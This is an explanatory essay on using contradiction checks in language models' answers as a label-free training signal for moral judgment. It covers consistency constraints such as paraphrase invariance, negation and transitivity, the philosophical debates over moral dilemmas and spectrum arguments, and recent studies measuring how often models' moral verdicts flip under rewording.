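# Consistency as a training signal for machine moral judgment

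## What is a label-free consistency signal, and why would anyone want one for moral judgment?

A label-free consistency signal is a training signal derived from a language model's own answers. A program checks those answers for contradictions, and nobody has to supply the correct answer to any question. In moral judgment, the answers are verdicts such as "permissible", "wrong" or "A is better than B".

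Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. You ask a model whether you should leave the call to help, and it says no. You then ask whether you should stay on the call rather than help, and it says no again, even though its first answer implied that staying was acceptable. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this example to illustrate a finding by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who gave moral dilemmas to human participants and four chat models from 2024. The models tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded. On everyday dilemmas in the style of a Reddit advice forum, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for humans and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

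You don't need a view about roommates to see that something has gone wrong. You either leave or stay, and two noes rule out both. At least one answer must be mistaken, and you can know that without knowing which. (The exact wording matters. If the questions were whether it would be *wrong* to leave and *wrong* to stay, two noes would be fine, since some choices are permissible either way.)

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general method for systems whose answers people cannot check directly. Write *f* for the model and *x₁*, *x₂* and so on for the questions. A person picks a condition *P* on the questions and a condition *Q* on the answers, such that whenever *P* holds of the questions, *Q* has to hold of the true answers, whatever those are. The model is consistent with respect to *P* and *Q* if, for all questions,

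$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

In the roommate example, *P* is the condition that each question asks about one of the only two options, and *Q* is the condition that exactly one answer is yes. In one of the paper's own examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, however good the team really is. In another example, closer to ethics, GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes.

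A single violation proves that the model has made an error somewhere, but passing any number of checks doesn't prove that its answers are right. A model that always tells you to help your roommate passes, and so does one that always tells you to stay on the call.

It also matters that the two questions describe the same case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models a Reddit post by a man who had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea. Three of the four blamed nobody. When the closing question, whether he was in the wrong, was replaced with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. These verdicts may not be contradictory, because the new line adds information about the man's attitude, and a sensible person could think that attitude bears on blame.

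Even when a paraphrase preserves a question's meaning, a model may change its answer without changing its judgment. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten frontier models on twenty dilemmas, separately varying the direction of the question, the order of the options and the answer words. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position.

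### Labels, rewards and the missing answer key

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from what came before. The resulting pretrained or "base" model assigns a probability to any continuation of any text, including the words "wrong" and "fine" after a description of somebody's behavior. Those probabilities partly reflect what people have written about such behavior. But a base model is an unreliable assistant because it may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further.

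Further training needs a target. The simplest kind is a label, an answer that someone attached to an example beforehand. One item in ETHICS, a widely used dataset of moral scenarios, pairs "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" with the claim that this was clearly wrong. The label is "true" or "false", and training makes the labeled answer more probable. A reward, by contrast, is a score for an answer that the model itself has produced. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, each gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For chat assistants, the scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

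In mathematics and programming a plain computer program can do the scoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that such training minimizes, which in slightly shortened form is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *y* is the model's answer, *y\** is the reference answer, and "verify" is an automatic check of one against the other. The first term falls as the model gets more answers right on average. The second, weighted by *β*, penalizes the model in training (*π_θ*) for drifting too far from a fixed reference model (*π_ref*). The check can be an algebra program, a proof checker, or a set of tests that run the model's code. Because there is no learned reward model, training can't exploit one's mistakes, although incorrect code can still pass a weak set of tests. *RLPR* (2025),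 which tries to extend this kind of training to other subjects, notes that such training works only where a robust verifier exists.

Ethics has no such verifier. Most of the formula would carry over to the roommate case, but nobody can write the "verify" function or fill in *y\**. You could use a person's or a panel's opinion as *y\**, but that would be a human label, and moral labels are hard to collect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, point out that annotators disagree and that norms vary between societies and over time.

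Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, think the difficulty isn't only in collecting labels, because reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Making one answer key out of many opinions therefore requires a rule for combining them. Different rules produce different keys, and nothing settles which rule to use. The combined opinion can even contradict itself when no individual does. Suppose three people rank three policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, and they are surely right to, since people can label gratuitous torture as wrong without first choosing a rule for combining opinions.

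Another reason to look past human ratings is that raters can miss contradictions altogether. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in the last experiment of their study. The version tuned for chat leaned strongly toward "no" and the pretrained version did not. A single model family is thin evidence about where the bias comes from in general. But Maier plausibly explains that people rated how good the responses seemed, and that ratings of this kind don't reveal this sort of fault. Someone who reads one reply at a time can't notice that it clashes with another.

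### Accuracy is not correctness

Most research on the moral judgment of language models uses answer keys. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 compared models' judgments with some reference standard, while 28 tested whether the judgments were consistent. Agreement with a dataset's human labels is benchmark accuracy, which doesn't establish that the model gets ethics right.

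Moral judgment datasets are usually published with modest claims about their labels. The Commonsense Norm Bank, which gathers about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, was released explicitly as a record of what its participants thought, not as a standard to follow. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote short scenarios for ETHICS, which includes only those on which enough annotators agreed, for example four out of five. Discarding the ambiguous scenarios makes the labels a better record of agreement, but it also removes many of the cases on which someone would want advice. A perfect score shows that a model agrees with these people about these scenarios, but not that its judgments are morally correct. Labels collected in a slaveholding society would have counted abolitionists' judgments as errors. The labels are still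 valuable, because where almost everyone agrees and there is no particular reason to suspect a shared prejudice, human agreement is probably the best evidence we have about right and wrong.

Consistency differs from accuracy, even on questions with undisputed answers. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for how similar a model's answers stay when a question is paraphrased, and applied it to nine small open models on two tests that have right answers. Consistency and accuracy were not significantly correlated. On a test of commonsense inference, accuracy rose from 31% for the smallest model in one family to 71% for the largest, while the consistency score fell from 0.164 to 0.146. The models are old and weak by current standards, so the exact relation may have changed.

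### Consistency and coherence

Consistent verdicts don't contradict one another under stated rules, and coherent verdicts also support or predict one another. A model might condemn lying to a customer or a tenant for profit but approve of lying to a patient for profit. No two of these verdicts contradict each other outright, because they concern different people. But they are incoherent, because someone who had seen the first two would have guessed the third wrong, and no evident principle yields all three.

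A program can check consistency pair by pair with a short list of rules, but checking coherence requires some measure of how well each verdict fits with the rest. Internal coherence maximization, a method that searches for a good set of labels for many cases at once, has a separate term for each. Writers don't always distinguish between the two words. Huang, for instance, calls a judgment "coherent" when a yes to "do you approve?" goes with a no to "do you oppose?", which is consistency in the narrower sense.

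### What "correct" could mean

Fluri and colleagues assume that every question has a true answer, even if nobody knows it. This assumption is harmless for chess positions and football results, but philosophers have long argued over whether it holds in ethics, and three of their positions matter here.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If it is true, there is a fact about whether you should leave the call, just as there is a fact in the football case, and one of the model's two answers is wrong. Constructivism is the view that a moral verdict is correct when it follows from an agent's own values. Two contradictory verdicts cannot both follow from a consistent set of values. For a language model, it is not obvious whether the relevant values would be the model's own, if it has any, the developer's, or the user's. Expressivism is the view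 that moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and do not primarily describe anything. On this view, the model's two answers are more like two instructions that nobody could follow together than two incompatible reports. Expressivists can still call one of the answers mistaken, but they have to explain what they mean by that.

So all three can find fault with the contradiction, but they disagree about what would count as fixing it. Labels are scarce whichever of them is right. Even a realist who thinks every dilemma has exactly one right answer has no agreed way to find it.

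Consistency also has some value that doesn't depend on any of this. Snoswell and colleagues count it among the marks of a reasonable agent, along with staying within the range of acceptable verdicts, giving adequate reasons, and making only reasonable mistakes. Other people can predict such an agent and cooperate with it. An adviser whose recommendation depends on which way round you phrase the question is a bad adviser, whatever the truth about ethics turns out to be.

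The larger hope is that consistency could help a model in some of the ways that reflection helps a person. Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by revising their general principles and their judgments about particular cases in light of each other until the two fit. They may reject a principle because it conflicts with a firm judgment, or change a judgment because it conflicts with a well-supported principle.

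Training against contradictions resembles a mechanical version of this, and the central question is whether removing contradictions leads a model toward correct verdicts or only to one consistent view among many. It may lead toward correct verdicts if most of the model's verdicts are right to begin with and its errors are scattered, because the errors will then tend to be the verdicts that fit badly with the rest. But a person who judges every act by its effect on total welfare and a person who refuses to lie whatever the consequences could each go through a thousand cases without a single contradiction. A consistency check would pass them both, even though they would disagree about many of the cases.

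## Which moral verdicts ought to agree with one another?

Before a program can look for contradictions, somebody has to decide which combinations of verdicts count as contradictory. A rule that forbids such a combination, without ruling out any one verdict in it, is a consistency constraint. The philosopher Ram Neta calls such rules "wide-scope" in *Coherence*. For example, you can comply with a ban on believing that it is raining while also believing that it isn't by dropping either belief, whereas a ban on believing "it is raining and it is not raining" rules out that particular belief. Moral constraints work like the first ban.

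The major ethical traditions all require some consistency. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) links deontology, the ethics of duty, to impartial rules, consequentialism to a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethics to integrity of character. Each presupposes that a person's commitments don't vary arbitrarily across equivalent situations. Hardly anyone defends arbitrary variation, but people disagree about which situations are equivalent and which differences are arbitrary.

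### Two wordings of one case

With *f* again standing for the model, write *x* ~ *x′* when *x* and *x′* ask the same question about the same case. Paraphrase invariance is the rule

$$x \sim x' \implies f(x) = f(x')$$

"Is it wrong to read your sister's diary?" and "Would reading your sister's diary be wrong?" should get the same answer. Whether the act is wrong depends on your sister, what she expects of you and why you want to look, and rewording the question changes none of these.

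A model could reasonably answer "yes" to "Is it wrong to snoop in your sister's diary?" and "it depends" to the original question, because "snoop" implies that you are being furtive and have no good reason. Many ordinary moral words, such as "betray", "nag" and "cruel", both describe an act and judge it. Philosophers call them thick terms. Replacing them with neutral words removes information from the case, but keeping them limits how much you can reword it.

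Wording is also evidence about the person who chose it. A man who writes that his girlfriend "threw a tantrum", rather than that she was upset, reveals something about how he treats her, even if the events were identical. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit while "holding the underlying moral conflict constant". This is a sensible aim, but the grounds for blaming one person can change even when the conflict stays the same, as arguably happened in the dispute about the girlfriend's tea.

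A cautious developer could require matching verdicts only for rewordings that are equivalent by grammar or arithmetic. If a disease threatens 600 people, for example, saving exactly 200 means that 400 die. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred a program like this to a gamble when the description mentioned lives saved, but most preferred the gamble when it mentioned deaths. The switch is hard to justify, unless some readers took "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". The strict rule is therefore almost indisputable, but it leaves out most of the ways two people might describe the same quarrel to a model, and those rewordings matter most to somebody seeking advice.

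### Wrong and not wrong

Write *W(a)* for "act *a* is wrong". The negation constraint is

$$\neg\,\big(W(a) \wedge \neg W(a)\big)$$

A model should not hold both that an act is wrong and that it is not wrong. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi, an early model built to give moral judgments, sometimes violated this rule. It rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society and the claim that such an action may be wrong, even though one of these claims must be true.

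The rule that a model should not judge the same act both wrong and not wrong needs little support from ethics. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model that held both verdicts would be committed to every other verdict as well. Its advice about the act would also be impossible to follow.

Moral dilemmas look like counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the best-known one, from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She has equal reason to save each child, and whichever she saves, she seems to fail the other.

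Someone can accept both that Sophie ought to do *A* and that she ought to refrain from *A* without breaking the negation constraint. If *OA* stands for "Sophie ought to do *A*", its contradictory is *¬OA*, which means that she has no duty to do *A*. *O¬A* is a different claim, that she has a duty to refrain from *A*. In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus made a similar point about rules, proposing that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. For example, a defense lawyer has to keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. She can't do both when the client lies under oath, but she could in a world where clients never lie, so her rules are consistent. Their consistency doesn't help her decide what to do when a client does lie.

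To derive a contradiction from a dilemma you need extra principles. One derivation uses these two:

$$OA \rightarrow \neg O\neg A$$

$$\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (OA \rightarrow OB)$$

The first principle is that no act is both required and forbidden. The second is that if doing *A* brings about *B* and you ought to do *A*, then you ought to do *B*. Suppose Sophie ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter, but can't save both. Saving her daughter means not saving her son, so by the second principle she ought not to save him. Saving him is then both required and forbidden, which contradicts the first principle. A contradiction also follows from two other principles: "ought" implies "can", and if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Together they imply that Sophie ought to save both children and therefore can, but she can't.

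Philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas usually give up one of these principles. Bernard Williams rejected the step from "each" to "both", and E. J. Lemmon rejected "ought implies can". Their opponents keep the principles and redescribe the case, so that Sophie's only duty is to save one child or the other. This is less evasive than it sounds, because if two strangers are drowning and you can reach only one, few people would say you did wrong, whichever one you saved. Bohse (2005), in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas*, rejects both responses. She argues that dilemmas exist, the principles hold, and the contradiction is real. She proposes a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything else. Her argument would undermine the negation constraint itself, but a model allowed to answer "wrong and also not wrong" could avoid any hard question,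 which seems a good enough reason to keep the constraint.

It seems better for a program to forbid calling the same act both "wrong" and "not wrong", but to allow "wrong to leave" together with "wrong to stay". People who believe in moral dilemmas think the second pair is sometimes the right answer. A developer who treats that pair as an error has adopted the first of the two displayed principles, perhaps without noticing.

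### Better than

Write *A ≻ B* for "*A* is better than *B*". Transitivity is the rule

$$A \succ B \ \text{ and } \ B \succ C \implies A \succ C$$

Suppose a charity asks a model to compare three programs, and the model ranks vaccinations above school meals, school meals above wells, and wells above vaccinations. The charity currently funds vaccinations. Because the model ranks wells higher, the charity decides that switching to wells is worth a $1,000 administrative fee. By the same reasoning, it pays another $1,000 to switch from wells to school meals, and another $1,000 to switch from school meals to vaccinations. It has then spent $3,000 on fees and is funding the same program as before.

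This is a money pump, the standard argument for transitivity. Neta says such arguments generally claim that if you violate a requirement of rationality, only good luck saves you from ruin. The charity may never meet anyone who offers it this series of switches, but its ranking would not protect it if it did.

The argument has a gap. A charity that can foresee the third switch may refuse the first, so a cycle doesn't always lead to ruin. And even if acting on a cycle is foolish, that is a fact about what to do, and doesn't obviously show that the three comparisons can't all be true. Defenders of transitivity can instead use an argument, associated with the philosopher John Broome, that transitivity is part of what comparative words mean. Someone who claimed that Ann was taller than Bea, Bea taller than Cat, and Cat taller than Ann would be misusing the word "taller".

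Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin think that "better than" is different from "taller than", and they support this with spectrum arguments. Take a year of agony and call it *P₀*. Let *P₁* be a very slightly milder pain that lasts two years. Most people would say that *P₁* is worse, since a barely noticeable relief doesn't make up for a whole extra year. Let *P₂* be slightly milder again and last four years. Carry on like this, doubling the time at every step, until *P₅₀* is a faint itch that lasts 2⁵⁰ years, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If the judgment about neighboring pains is right all the way along, then

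$$P_0 \succ P_1 \succ P_2 \succ \dots \succ P_{50}$$

and transitivity gives *P₀ ≻ P₅₀*. The year of agony is better than the itch. But many people are confident that the itch is better than the agony, however long it lasts. They can't keep that judgment, all fifty of the judgments about neighbors, and transitivity.

There are three ways to respond. Someone who measures suffering by multiplying intensity by duration will say that the itch is worse. If every step reduces the intensity by a tenth and doubles the time, the total grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, and the itch ends up nearly six trillion times as bad as the agony. Someone else may think that the badness of itching has a ceiling, however long the itching lasts, and that this ceiling lies below the badness of a year of agony. Because the series then starts above the ceiling and ends below it, there must be a step where doubling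 the length of a pain and making it slightly milder doesn't make things worse, which is hard to believe of any particular step. Rachels and Temkin instead give up transitivity. Temkin argues that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration determines which of two neighboring pains is worse, but the kind of pain is what matters when comparing agony with an itch.

An obvious complaint is that nobody has any idea what a quadrillion years of itching would be like. This does weaken the judgment about the two ends of the series, and rather more than it weakens transitivity. It would be odd, anyway, to use quadrillion-year itches to excuse a cycle among vaccinations, wells and school meals, where a mistake in one of the comparisons is a much likelier explanation. Long chains are harder. Suppose a model gives the popular answer to each question about the fifty-one pains. A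 program that trains against cycles must then change either a judgment about neighbors or the judgment about the ends. Philosophers disagree about which of these to change, and the program may choose according to something as incidental as which answer the model gave with the least confidence. (Population ethics contains a relative of this puzzle, the mere addition paradox.)

### Like cases

A familiar moral demand is to treat like cases alike. Write *R(c)* for the morally relevant features of case *c*. Then

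$$R(c) = R(c') \implies f(c) = f(c')$$

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare called this requirement universalizability and thought it followed from the meaning of moral words. In one of his examples, a man wants to imprison his debtor but also owes money to someone else. If he thinks he ought to imprison his debtor, he must also think his own creditor ought to imprison him, unless he can point to some difference between the two debts besides who owes them. The reasoning is that verdicts rest on reasons, and a reason that applies to one person applies to anyone else in the same position.

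Part of this is easy to automate. A program can swap the names in a story and check that the verdict follows the roles rather than the names. But swapping names alone won't find many inconsistencies, and no two real cases match in every detail. To do more, the program needs a list of the features that go into *R*.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that anyone could write this list, because he thinks that what a feature contributes depends on what else is true of the case. If you borrowed a book from me, that is normally a reason to give it back. But if I stole the book from the library, he thinks you have no reason to return it to me, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs. Two cases could therefore match on every feature in a program's list and still deserve opposite verdicts because of something nobody thought to include.

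Dancy's critics reply that the relevant feature was always "borrowed from its rightful owner", not "borrowed from me". This handles the stolen book but not a rightful owner who plans to burn the only copy, and Dancy's point is that there will always be another case like this. A particularist could still agree that two cases alike in every respect must get the same verdict. So both sides can accept a weaker constraint: when a model gives different verdicts on two similar cases, some difference between the cases must justify this. A program can't check this unaided, because somebody has to judge whether the difference the model cites justifies the different verdicts.

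### Principles and verdicts on cases

People also expect a model's general claims to match what it says about particular situations. Let *F(x)* mean that act *x* has some feature, such as being a lie. If the model accepts the principle below on the left, and act *a* has the feature, then it can't accept the verdict on the right:

$$\forall x\,\big(F(x) \rightarrow W(x)\big), \quad F(a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{not } \neg W(a)$$

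*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* looks for this sort of mismatch in Delphi by comparing its answers to general moral questionnaires with its judgments of short stories. People use stated principles to predict behavior, so a mismatch can mislead them. If a model's answers reject all deception but it then helps a colleague mislead an investor, anyone who relied on those answers was falsely reassured.

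Principles are rarely that clean, however. When someone says that lying is wrong, they may mean that every lie is wrong, or only that being a lie counts against an act. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that most moral principles were of the second kind, and he denied that they could be put in a fixed order of importance. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but a very important promise can matter more than a mild harm. On this view, a model can condemn lying and still approve of a lie to a murderer without contradiction. The constraint applies only to principles without exceptions, and there may be few of those that anyone should accept.

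Even when moral judgments really do conflict, the conflict doesn't show which one to revise. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus says that justice consists in speaking the truth and paying your debts. Socrates asks whether you should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad. Nearly everyone agrees that you shouldn't, and that the definition should be rejected. A training method that always adjusted verdicts to fit stated principles would instead keep the definition and conclude that you should return the weapon.

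### Should consistency be the default?

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to treat moral consistency as an unqualified good. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each one, inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. They propose treating consistency as a defeasible norm, from which a model may deviate when recognizable moral or contextual reasons justify it and the model makes those reasons transparent. They recommend an approach to alignment that accommodates several moral outlooks and pays more attention to how a model reaches its verdicts, and they sketch a benchmark to go with it.

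The disputes above suggest where such a norm would be useful. A model might approve of returning one borrowed book but not another, and cite the theft as the reason. It might tell someone in Sophie's position that every option involves some wrong. Changes over time matter too. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Moral Change or Noise?* that people's moral preferences often evolve, and that alignment methods should respect legitimate changes of mind while ignoring those that come from inattention or bias. A model can change its verdict in response to a good argument without malfunctioning, but changing it just because the question was repeated is probably a malfunction.

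Some objections to consistency are really objections to opinionated models. *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, by Myers, quotes the Stanford researcher Jared Moore, who says that "we don't want perfect consistency" and would like models to represent a range of ideas on controversial questions. A model can do this without contradicting itself by describing the same range of views to everyone who asks.

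Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that truths form a connected web and that lies don't fit into it. Queloz (2025) asks how far this idea extends to normative domains such as ethics, where the truth may be less systematic. If important values conflict, a model trained to eliminate every conflict among its verdicts might miss part of the moral truth.

It is hard to decide when a defeasible norm has been defeated, because language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that models which withstood adversarial questioning about their verdicts still failed tests of structural coherence, so a model that can defend a verdict evidently may not be able to keep to it. If any plausible reason could justify an exception, the norm would rule out almost nothing. Someone therefore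 has to check whether the reasons are good, and a judgment that a particular moral reason is good enough is a moral label. Stenseke and colleagues are probably right that consistency should yield to good reasons, but their proposal would bring back much of the human judgment that a label-free signal was supposed to avoid.

### How much of this is a moral decision?

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* treats structural floors on coherent behavior as "target-independent", meaning that a system must satisfy them whatever values its developers are aiming for. This is fair for the strict negation constraint, because people of every moral outlook, apart from a few philosophers with unusual views about logic, can accept that an act isn't both wrong and not wrong. It's also fair for the requirement that verdicts stay the same under rewordings that change only the grammar.

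Consistency constraints become less neutral as they become more useful. Forbidding the verdict "wrong either way" requires a position on moral dilemmas, and enforcing transitivity over long chains requires one on how suffering adds up. Formal theories of coherence aren't neutral either. Neta cites a proof by Moretti and Akiba that several well-known measures of coherence score the same information differently depending on how it is divided into statements. He concludes that you can't define the kind of coherence that matters without already relying on a view of what is rational.

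The developer's largest moral decision is which cases to treat as the same. Suppose a developer takes a story about slaughtering a pig for meat, changes "pig" to "dog", and requires the same verdict. Many vegetarians would call this a plain test of consistency, but many people who eat bacon and keep a dog would say the change makes it a different case. The same problem arises when a fellow citizen is replaced with a foreigner, or one's own child with a stranger's. The developer hasn't supplied the correct answer to any of these questions, so the signal is still label-free in the sense defined earlier. But by requiring the same verdict for the pig and the dog, the developer has ruled out the view, held by most people in many countries, that slaughtering a pig for meat is acceptable and slaughtering a dog is not.

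## How consistent are language models' moral verdicts now?

Recent language models mostly give the same moral verdict when someone changes a few irrelevant words in the case. They change their verdict much more often when the same story is retold in the third person, or when the instructions ask for reasons before the verdict. Published rates of inconsistency range from near zero to 78%, mostly because studies differ in what they varied and what they counted as a contradiction.

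### Scoring the spread of answers

SaGE, a 2024 score for how consistently a model answers paraphrased questions, is now mainly of historical interest. Bonagiri and colleagues used a language model to write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, then had eleven models answer them.

To score a model's consistency on one question, a program converts each of the model's answers into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program measures the similarity of every pair of answers and combines the results into one score, which is higher when the answers are closer in meaning. Bonagiri and colleagues also tried a second version, in which a language model wrote down the general rule behind each answer, such as "you should give money to the poor", and the program compared these rules instead.

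GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on answers, at 0.681, followed by GPT-4 at 0.641. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, scored 0.243. When the program compared rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 0.478 and a version of Llama 2 scored highest, at 0.575.

These scores measure how similar the answers' embeddings are, not how often the verdicts contradict each other. If a model condemns a lie once because it is disrespectful and once because it will backfire, the different reasons lower the score even though the verdict is the same. Two answers that differ mainly by the word "not" can still have similar embeddings. On a sample of 500 items, the score had only a moderate correlation (0.56) with human raters' judgments of whether pairs of answers were equivalent. Still, making the models' word choice more or less random barely changed the score on paraphrased questions, so the inconsistency wasn't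 just chance.

### Retelling the same quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted changed verdicts instead of comparing texts. In their March 2026 study, four models read each Reddit dilemma and decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They could also decline to give a verdict. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote up to eleven altered versions of each dilemma, nearly 30,000 in all:

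- Three had surface edits, such as a missing sentence or a different time of day.
- Two retold the story from a new point of view, either in neutral first-person prose or in the third person.
- Six added a line meant to sway the verdict, for instance that most people thought the narrator had overreacted.

A verdict "flipped" if it differed from the one the model had given most often in three readings of the original.

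On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the story the same and changed the instructions. In one variation, they asked for an explanation before the verdict. In another, they moved the instructions into the system message, the part of the input where developers usually set rules for a model. In a third, they gave no instructions and let the model reply in any form. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped, except in the first column, which gives the percentage of dilemmas on which three readings of the original text didn't all agree.

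| Model | Same text, three readings | Surface edits | Added persuasion | New point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
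| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than the background noise in the first column. This seems to understate the effect of the edits. When three readings disagree, usually only one departs from the majority. A fourth reading would therefore depart from the majority at about a third of the rate in the first column, or roughly 1% of the time for GPT-4.1. Surface edits flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. Some of those edits may have removed a sentence that mattered, but trivial changes probably have a small but real effect.

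Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict withstood surface edits but flipped when someone else seemed to be telling the story. Two reviewers checked 100 altered dilemmas and judged that every one kept the core conflict. But the retold stories also dropped the forum's slang, and the models received evaluation prompts written for the new format. New instructions alone flipped more than a fifth of verdicts, so the new prompts may account for some of the 24.3%.

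The last column matters most for ordinary users, who don't normally ask a chatbot to pick a verdict from a list. With the usual instructions, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. Without them, they did so in 9.2%, and in 21% they didn't assign blame. They mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. These figures are uncertain, because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 66% of it. Still, someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot is much less likely to be told they were in the wrong than the structured tests suggest.

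A model's own uncertainty helps predict which verdicts will flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 of the original dilemmas fifteen times and calculated the normalized entropy of its verdicts,

$$H = \frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{v} q_v \log\frac{1}{q_v}$$

Here *q_v* is the share of the fifteen readings that gave verdict *v*, and the sum runs over the five possible verdicts. The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. Twelve verdicts of one kind and three of another give about 0.31. Depending on the model, the fitted chance of a flip was between 15% and 25% at an entropy of 0.05, and between 35% and 55% at 0.4.

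The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so many flips happened in cases where the model had shown little uncertainty. The paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures come from an analysis that used one set of readings to measure uncertainty and another to set the original verdict. The unstable cases tended to be morally ambiguous, and human labels are hardest to get for such cases.

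### Newer models and more thinking

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 scenarios in May 2026. Each model answered each scenario three times in an "instant" mode and three times in a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out reasoning before answering.

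Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs in each mode. Ten pairs are too few to confirm the apparent large improvement on the earlier models, because a model that flips on 7.5% of rewordings, the average for surface edits in the older study, would still match on all ten pairs 46% of the time. The five models together had 2 mismatches out of 50 in instant mode (4%) and 4 out of 50 in thinking mode (8%). The newer models may well be steadier, but these results would be unsurprising even if they weren't.

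Verdicts also flip more often on harder scenarios. All five models agreed on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios in instant mode. If most of the paraphrase pairs were as easy as those 79, high agreement on them is weak evidence of consistency on harder ones.

Another ten scenarios each came in three versions that differed in a personal detail such as race, religion, age or criminal history. DeepSeek's verdicts varied within three of the ten sets in instant mode and one in thinking mode. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from two to one, and for Claude and Gemini it was one in both modes. Some of this variation may not be a mistake, since a person's age or criminal record can be morally relevant.

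Switching on thinking changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts. Claude was among the most stable, but its "thinking" averaged only 33 tokens, compared with 2,639 for Qwen, so its stability is weak evidence of what longer reflection would do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried four earlier reasoning models and found that 19.4% of their verdicts still changed with the instructions. These models wrote out checks of their own conclusions mainly on the cases where their verdicts were least stable. This is probably because hard cases prompt more checking, not because checking causes verdicts to change, but the checking evidently didn't make their verdicts stable.

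### Where the figure of 78% comes from

*Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026) tested three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on four scenarios. Each scenario came with nine different closing remarks, three each about duty, consequences and character, always followed by "Is this morally correct?" The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, about ten times the rate for surface edits.

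A team of human annotators and AI agents built on Google's Gemini translated the replies into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. They then looked for conflicts between replies to the three remarks of the same kind.

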